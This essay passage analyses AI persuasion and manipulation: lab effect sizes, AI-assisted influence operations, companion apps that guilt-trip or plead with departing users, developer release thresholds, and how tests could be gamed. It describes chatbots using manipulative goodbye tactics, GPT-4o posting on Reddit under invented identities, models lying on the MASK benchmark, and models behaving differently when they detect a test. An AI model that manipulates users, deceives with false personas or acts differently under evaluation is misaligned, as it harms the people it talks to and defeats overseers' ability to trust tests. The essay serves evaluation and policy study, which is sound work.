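About one in every 2,300 people who see the ad has a lasting change of mind. A chatbot twice as persuasive would double the total, but so would an ad that got 1.8% of viewers to talk to the chatbot.

The real total would probably be lower than the survey effect multiplied by the number of ad recruits, because the two factors aren't independent. In the chat transcripts, people recruited through a paid survey site seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through the ads.

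Chen and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot would cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional video ads. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites nearly the same figures as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap. But the comparison depends heavily on how much of a video ad's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. Chen and colleagues put this question to 12 experts, whose median answer was 14% and lowest was 1%. The researchers used the 1% for the video ads and applied no such discount to the chatbot. With the median answer, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

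Models have become more persuasive since then. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign ads, whereas the 2025 study had found no advantage. Greater persuasiveness increases the effect of each conversation, but not people's willingness to start one.

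A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to advertise to get people to use it. If it had 100 million users and covertly moved opinion by 1 percentage point, a million people would change their answer, at least for a while. So a result that looks reassuring about a political campaign with a new chatbot is less reassuring about a large AI company, or about anyone who could secretly alter its model.

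### The missing traces

Even if AI can out-argue expert persuaders, it may have trouble influencing people in elections and on social media. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks the main obstacle is getting people's attention, and that being persuasive is the easy part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the laboratory results "easy-mode persuasion", since participants have volunteered to listen and probably don't hold their opinions very strongly.

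His best evidence comes from campaigns that used AI to text with voters before the November 2026 US midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day, mostly to learn what voters care about and sometimes to change their minds. According to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is two or three long conversations for every 1,000 voters targeted. The campaign reached many voters but held the attention of few, much as Chen and colleagues had found with their ads.

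Tadepalli's argument from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. He argues that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. However, viewers can't discuss an AI-generated video with the model that made it, so its failure to persuade would be weak evidence about chatbots. Polls also miss for many reasons, so a four-point error in one direction could easily hide a half-point effect in the other.

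Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. Linch's best guess is that AI is, overall, more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, in which AI usually beats professionals.

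The same article also suggests that laboratory studies understate what models can do. OpenAI had asked contractors to rate arguments GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich later ran GPT-4o on the forum itself without telling users, and the model's accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile for changing minds. The accounts sometimes used invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim. Linch argues that this deceit makes the test more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will also lie.

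The two percentiles aren't directly comparable, since contractors judged the quality of arguments in one case and forum users reacted to them in the other. The lies may have helped, but the Zurich researchers had no honest version for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much. They also didn't have to win people's attention, because the forum's users had asked for counter-arguments. The episode suggests that a model free to deceive could have a larger effect per conversation than ethical studies find, but not that more people would listen to it.

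Another reply to Tadepalli is that successful covert influence would be hard to see. He points out that the bot accounts he sees on social media are unconvincing, but he might mistake convincing ones for people. This is a good reason to discount impressions of what bots achieve, but it isn't evidence that hidden influence is large. When Velez and colleagues looked for such influence with a control group, they found very little.

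### Many articles and few readers

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns. None of the five operations it covered scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads to real audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, fits this pattern less neatly. It described one Iranian and one Russian campaign that used ChatGPT.

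The Iranian campaign's operators invented seven journalists, and nearly 100 articles appeared under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also used ChatGPT to write social media comments in bulk, but the comments seem to have attracted little attention.

The Russian campaign relied much less on AI-written propaganda. Its operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to fake leaked documents. Much of what the centre published appears to have been original work by local staff who didn't know they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Yet OpenAI rated this campaign Category 5, the highest level of any it had disrupted, according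 to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

Counting AI-written articles and comments would probably have made the Iranian campaign look like the greater threat. Volume is a poor guide to threat because text is now nearly free to produce, while getting a newspaper to repeat a false story still takes contacts, a plausible front or a good forgery. The Russian case weakens Tadepalli's claim that such operations get nowhere, but supports his view that their problem isn't a shortage of persuasive text.

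Even a Category 5 rating describes how far a story travelled, not how many people believed it. The operators said they had got false narratives into news outlets, but people who report to a superior have a motive to exaggerate. Measuring the effect on opinion would require a control group, which people running a covert campaign are unlikely to provide.

### When users say goodbye

Apps that offer an AI friend or partner avoid most of these obstacles. The user has already chosen to talk, and the company's goal is often small and immediate, to keep the conversation going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how often such apps use emotional pressure when someone says goodbye and whether the pressure works.

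To measure how often apps manipulate users who try to leave, researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the reply. PolyBuzz used a manipulative tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. Two of the researchers labelled the replies and agreed almost perfectly (an alpha of at least 0.91 for every app), probably because pressure on someone who has just said goodbye is easier to recognise than an exaggerated danger in a policy debate.

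To measure the effect, the researchers asked 1,161 people to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The software chose at random between a friendly farewell and one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

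| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that the user will miss something | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
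| Plea not to be abandoned | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking significantly longer than the neutral farewell did. The software chose the replies at random, so this is better evidence that the tactics work than a correlation between cues and outcomes would be.

The two tactics the apps used most, the complaint and the plea, made up over half of the manipulative replies but had the smallest effects. Across the five tactics, the rank correlation between frequency and messages sent is −0.8. Five tactics are too few to establish a pattern, and each was represented by a single line, so a better-written plea might have done more. Still, the effects differ enough to make a simple count misleading. If two apps each use a manipulative reply in 30% of goodbyes, one that only hints at something the user will miss gains about one extra message per goodbye (0.3 × 3.37), while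 one that only pleads gains about 0.2.

More messages may not mean that the user was persuaded. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, and some were annoyed. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Some of the effect may also come from simply asking a question, since "You're leaving already?" gave people something to answer and the neutral farewell didn't. A harmless question, such as whether the user had enjoyed the chat, would have been a useful extra comparison.

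The hint, by contrast, kept people in the conversation by making them curious about what the chatbot would say. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before the user left, and every participant in the sample who replied to that line showed curiosity. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint was about equally effective after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, and people who received it didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did.

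The side effects varied just as much. Refusing to let users go and pleading with them greatly increased their intention to quit, and people also said they would be more likely to criticise the app to others. The hint had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. The hint was the most effective tactic and one of the least damaging to the company, so customer complaints may not discourage companies from using it.

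However, these effects come from paid participants who were new to the chatbot, and the quitting figures come from people imagining themselves as users. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might find a plea much harder to ignore, or might have learned to ignore it. The extra time averaged at most about 80 seconds, which most people would consider a minor harm if it happened once.

A tactic that prolongs a single session could reduce use over months. A plea that keeps someone for another 26 seconds tonight may lead them to delete the app next week. Small delays could also add up to a habit. The companies could find out by randomly varying the replies and checking which users still used the app three months later, and how much time they spent on it.

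## Which measure safety rules should use

A regulator could ban companion apps from using pleas and guilt trips when users say goodbye, or could limit how much longer the apps' replies keep people talking. The ban would cover pleas not to be abandoned, which had little effect, while the limit would mainly affect hints that the user will miss something, which sound almost harmless but worked best at keeping people talking. Companies that build general-purpose models face a similar choice when they decide whether a model is safe to release, and most haven't settled on a measure.

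### What companies test now

The most developed rule is the "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation that Google DeepMind (2025) introduced. The current version is in the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably be expected to follow. The framework gives no number for either the capability or the harm, and it describes the level as exploratory.

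A model that reached the level could still go on sale. Google DeepMind would first add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company would consider how many people would get access, how often people had misused similar models and what rival models could already do. It hasn't published its alert threshold for manipulation, the lower warning level that Gemini 3 Pro stayed below.

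Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind measured both how often it used manipulative cues (propensity) and how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). The company relied mainly on efficacy because the capability level it was testing for concerns what people could do with the model. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to manipulate, so it would have looked worse under a rule based on cues. But the company found no significant difference in how far the two models changed beliefs or behaviour.

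The test with people was small, though, with 610 participants, of whom 189 read cards and 421 talked to a chatbot. Even with 421 people in each group, the share who changed their minds would have to differ by about 10 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore have been several points more persuasive than its predecessor without the test showing it.

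For the next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a figure. The model's largest odds ratio for belief change, relative to a comparison without AI, was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. If the comparison material changed 20 minds in 100, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that the chatbot changed about 47. Akbulut and colleagues later measured an odds ratio of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro in finance, where the cards were weak. A fixed limit of 4 would have passed the model in the release test and failed it in the finance study. (Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, which appears in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* with an update from October 2026.)

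OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a sharper focus on particular severe risks, which no longer included persuasion. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and calls it "entirely unpersuasive". Shyam Krishna, a policy researcher at RAND Europe, suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

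OpenAI has since put manipulation back in its rules, but without a test for it. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It describes three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release deals with influence operations better than testing it beforehand.

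xAI, which makes Grok, has used a behavioural rate as a release limit. Under the rules in xAI (2025), a model had to lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The benchmark gives a model a reason to lie, asks it separately what it believes, and counts how often the two answers contradict each other. xAI listed this limit under loss of control, meaning the risk that people can no longer direct or stop a model, and not under manipulation.

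The MASK limit was generous, and xAI didn't always keep to it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI justified this by saying the model was less capable than Grok 4 and few people would use it as a general assistant. The newer rules in xAI (2026), which took effect in June, name harmful manipulation as a risk but give no number for it, and they no longer include the MASK limit.

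xAI's test of persuasion involves no people. In a game called MakeMeSay, a model has 15 turns to get another model to say a codeword without saying it first or letting the other model guess it. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games and Grok 4 won 13%. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20's persuasive abilities posed no significant risk. But Grok 4 raised people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 21 points in Costello and colleagues' experiment, so losing this game is poor evidence that a model can't persuade people.

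Microsoft added manipulation to its list of tracked risks in February 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines levels from low to critical for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but Microsoft is still researching how to test for manipulation and what standard a model must meet.

### What European rules require

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques meet two further conditions. They must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability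 or social or economic situation.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, all of these conditions must be met, and lawful persuasion is excluded. So neither propensity nor efficacy alone could establish a breach. A chatbot that persuades millions of people with honest arguments uses no banned technique. If a chatbot guilt-trips users but changes nobody's decision, it probably doesn't cause the required kind of harm. The law sets no numerical threshold for any of these conditions.

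Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the Code's definition of harmful manipulation, which covers distorting behaviour or beliefs "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Under the Code, developers must always assess this risk, and they set their own risk tiers, which should describe capabilities.

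METR's template shows that measurable tiers for manipulation are far less developed than those for cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, it proposes a tier for models that succeed half the time on challenges that would take a human expert eight hours. For manipulation, the August 2025 version has a blank and a note that someone should define a measurable tier.

| Rule | What triggers it | Number |
|---|---|---|
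| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation level | Capability to change beliefs and behaviour, with likely severe harm | None published |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework since April 2025 | Persuasion not tracked | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No tier; monitoring after release | None |
| xAI, December 2025 | Rate of lying under pressure | Below 50% |
| xAI, June 2026 | Capability, with likely large-scale harm | None |
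| Microsoft | Not yet decided | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Technique, distorted decision and actual or likely harm | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers that each developer defines | Left to developers |

### Limiting attempts

A developer can count a model's attempts at manipulation before release without exposing anyone to them, and can easily repeat the count on every new version. The developer also has more control over how a model replies than over how people react. An attempt can also wrong someone even if it fails, as when a chatbot tells a grieving widow that her husband would be ashamed of her for not investing.

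A limit on manipulative attempts would restrict the pushy chatbot from the opening example but allow the quiet one, which sold ten times as much. If the aim is to stop people losing their savings, the limit would restrict the wrong chatbot.

A defender of a limit on manipulative moves can reply that it is meant to restrict attempts at manipulation, not to predict losses. Laws against fraud also cover failed attempts, and a swindler shouldn't go free because his letters were badly written. I find this convincing as long as nobody cites a low count as evidence that a model is unpersuasive.

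Safety rules may also work better if they limit the attempts that are easiest to recognise. Judges agree far more often about whether a model argued for violence than about whether it exaggerated a danger. A rule that a model must refuse to recruit for terrorists is therefore easier to enforce than one that allows manipulative cues in at most 10% of replies. A percentage limit also needs a reason for its cutoff, and it is hard to see why a model should be allowed to lie in 49% of tests but not in 51%.

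### Limiting effects

A rule that limits how much an AI persuades people covers any tactic that works, including cherry-picked figures, invented statistics and tactics nobody has thought to list. A changed belief is also closer to the harm than a phrase in a transcript. Someone who has moved her pension into a bad fund has the same problem whether the chatbot persuaded her with fear or with misleading charts.

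Efficacy scores also count honest persuasion. Suppose one chatbot persuades an extra 10 people in 100 to take a medicine they need by explaining the evidence, and another persuades an extra 10 in 100 to stop taking it by inventing side effects. Both score 10, so the score can't show which one manipulated people. A developer that had to keep the score low might make its models worse at explaining things.

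Measuring persuasion of every kind makes sense for rules about misuse, such as Google DeepMind's level, because anyone who wants to mislead people can give a skilled persuader a bad cause. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. The case for this measure is much weaker when assessing how an ordinary chatbot treats its users, because a high score could simply mean that the chatbot gives good advice.

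Testers could partly separate persuasion by good evidence from persuasion by deception by having a model argue for both true and false claims. A model that relies on good evidence should move people much further towards the truth than away from it. GPT-4o showed no such difference when it discussed conspiracy theories, until researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. Comparing the two effects gives better evidence of deception than either score alone. The test requires claims whose truth is settled, so it wouldn't help with an argument about Medicaid.

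### Reporting both

Akbulut and colleagues favour measuring both propensity and efficacy, since neither can substitute for the other. High propensity and high efficacy also need different remedies. A developer can retrain a model that uses guilt trips too often. That retraining won't help if the model is extremely persuasive without them, and the developer may need to restrict who can give it hidden goals.

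A company that reports both how many manipulative cues a model uses and how much it persuades must still decide whether the model passes, and it can stress whichever result looks better. After finding that Gemini 3 Pro used more cues than its predecessor, Google DeepMind said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and explore further safeguards. The model still passed because the company had chosen to judge it mainly on efficacy.

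A rule could prevent this by attaching a consequence to each figure in advance. For example, a developer might have to retrain any model that uses manipulative cues more often than the last one did, and add safeguards to any model whose effect on beliefs exceeds a limit. Nobody would have to decide how to weigh cues against belief change in a single score. However, some harmless models would fail by chance, since each extra test adds to the risk of a false alarm.

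### Weighing reach and safeguards

A laboratory score leaves out how many people will use a model, what they will use it for and what the developer does to prevent misuse. These can matter more than the score. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot, for example, influenced people far less over eight weeks of ordinary use than a single open conversation did. Microsoft notes that risks from persuasion often depend on how a company deploys a model. On this view, a very persuasive model that only a few hundred researchers can use may be safer than a mediocre one in a popular companion app.

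Before release, though, the developer has to guess at most of these factors, and they can change quickly. A model built for a small business product may reach a hundred million people after one commercial deal, and if the developer publishes its weights, nobody can restore safeguards that users remove. Another difficulty is that Google DeepMind's framework counts a release as less risky if rivals already offer similar models with few safeguards, so several companies could each justify a release by pointing to the others.

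Relying on monitoring alone would mean waiting for harm. OpenAI's investigators found the Russian front organisation in Latin America only after its stories had spread widely. Monitoring also works better against an organised campaign, which leaves suspicious accounts behind, than against a chatbot that gives slightly slanted advice in millions of private conversations.

Supporters of weighing reach can use a test of effects to decide when a model needs a closer look, then use reach to decide how strong the safeguards should be. They would repeat the calculation whenever the number of users or the product changes. Google DeepMind's framework follows roughly this order, testing capability first and then assessing the remaining risk. I think that order is better than OpenAI's because it includes a test that the developer can fail before anyone uses the model.

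### One decision under four rules

Suppose a regulator must decide whether three models can go on sale. A pushy model uses many manipulative cues but persuades few people, a quiet one uses few cues but persuades many, and a partly tested one has uncertain results on both measures. A model's effect is the extra share of people who adopt a harmful belief after talking to it, compared with a control group. All the figures are invented.

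| | Pushy model | Quiet model | Half-tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a cue (range) | 40% (35–45) | 4% (3–5) | 9% (5–15) |
| Effect in percentage points (95% interval) | 3 (1 to 5) | 14 (12 to 16) | 8 (2 to 14) |
| People per group in the experiment | 4,800 | 4,800 | 530 |
| Expected users | 50 million | 1 million | 30 million |

The regulator could allow cues in at most 10% of replies, or an effect of at most 10 points, or apply both limits. To take account of reach, she could instead limit the number of people each model would sway:

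*people swayed = users × share who meet a harmful conversation despite the safeguards × effect*

If 1% of users have such a conversation, the pushy model would sway 50 million × 1% × 3%, or 15,000 people. The quiet model would sway 1,400 and the half-tested model 24,000. Suppose the limit is 20,000.

| Rule | Pushy model | Quiet model | Half-tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, best estimate | Fail | Pass | Pass |
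| Attempts, upper end of range | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Effects, best estimate | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Effects, upper end of interval | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Both limits, best estimates | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Both limits, upper ends | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| People swayed, best estimate | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| People swayed, upper end of interval | Fail | Pass | Fail |

On the best estimates, a different set of the three models passes under each rule. Every model passes under at least two rules and fails under at least one, so a developer who could choose the rule after seeing the results could get any of the models approved.

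Verdicts based on reach are also the easiest to overturn. If the developer put the quiet model into an app with 100 million users, the model would sway about 140,000 people, seven times the limit. If the pushy model's safeguards worked less well than expected and 3% of users had a harmful conversation instead of 1%, it would sway 45,000 people and also exceed the limit.

### The estimate or the upper end

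The half-tested model passes the limit on effects if the regulator uses the best estimate of 8 points, and fails if she uses the upper end of the interval, 14 points. Either verdict is defensible because the experiment was too small to show whether the model exceeds the limit. Her choice of rule determines which side gets the benefit of the doubt.

The next table shows how often a model would pass, depending on its true effect and the size of the experiment. It assumes that about half of all participants end up with the belief in question.

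| True effect | People per group | Passes if the estimate is at most 10 | Passes if the upper end is at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points (over the limit) | 530 | 26% | less than 1% |
| 12 points (over the limit) | 4,800 | 2.5% | less than 1% |
| 5 points (under the limit) | 530 | 95% | 37% |
| 5 points (under the limit) | 4,800 | more than 99% | more than 99% |

A rule based on the estimate gives developers a reason to run small experiments, which an overly persuasive model has a fair chance of passing by luck. If the developer of the 12-point model ran the small experiment three times and reported only the best result, the model would pass about 59% of the time. A rule based on the upper end encourages large experiments instead, since a safe model usually fails a small one. Large experiments are expensive, so a company with little money might have to hold back a harmless model because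 it couldn't afford to show that the model is safe.

The worst rule would pass any model that isn't significantly more persuasive than its predecessor. Such a rule is easier to satisfy with a smaller experiment, and it would also miss gradual change. If each of five new models were 2 points more persuasive than the one before, every comparison might fall short of significance, but the last model would be 10 points more persuasive than the original. Comparing every model with the same printed arguments, as well as with its predecessor, would make this drift easier to see.

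Google DeepMind's general policy is closer to using the upper end. It adds safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level. OpenAI says it treats some models the same way. But without a published number for manipulation, nobody outside the companies can check how much doubt would lead them to add safeguards.

### How developers could game the tests

Any limit gives developers a reason to improve the score without making the model safer. If the limit is on the number of manipulative moves, they can do this through training. xAI uses a language model during training to judge how bad an unwanted behaviour is, and lowers the reward accordingly. This is a sensible way to reduce such behaviour, but a low count afterwards may only mean that the model avoids the phrases such judges flag.

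A rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to the danger. Grok 4.20 lied on 27% of MASK questions, compared with 43% for Grok 4, and xAI thinks the improvement may be due to better instruction-following. If so, the model might lie just as readily for a customer who instructed it to. In xAI's automated audits, Grok 4.20 was more vulnerable to customer instructions that encouraged misuse, which xAI also attributes to better instruction-following.

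Models may behave differently when they detect a test. Grok 4.20's output mentioned a possible test in 9% of the audits, and xAI acknowledges that the model could have detected the test in others without mentioning it. A model that used pressure only outside tests would have a low count but could still manipulate its users.

Experiments with people are harder to game by training, because a developer can't easily teach a model to look unpersuasive while it persuades people. But the developer can still make the model look less persuasive by choosing subjects on which people rarely change their minds, giving the control group unusually good arguments, or testing a version that refuses to argue for anything harmful. GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories are reassuring about the released version, but they don't show how persuasive the model would be if someone removed those refusals,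 as Kowal and colleagues did with GPT-4o's.

Testers therefore need results both with and without the safeguards. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further, is one of the main ways to stop a model from refusing requests. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company in 2025 because its updated framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

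Measuring both how often an AI tries to manipulate people and how much it changes their minds makes cheating harder, because testers can see when training has reduced the attempts but not their effect.

If a model uses fewer manipulative moves but persuades people as much as before, it may still be manipulating them, or it may have replaced its guilt trips with good arguments. To find out, an independent tester could check the model's factual claims, look for important omissions, and see whether it is still as persuasive when it argues for something false. The tester should also keep the subjects and the judge secret until the developer has finished training.
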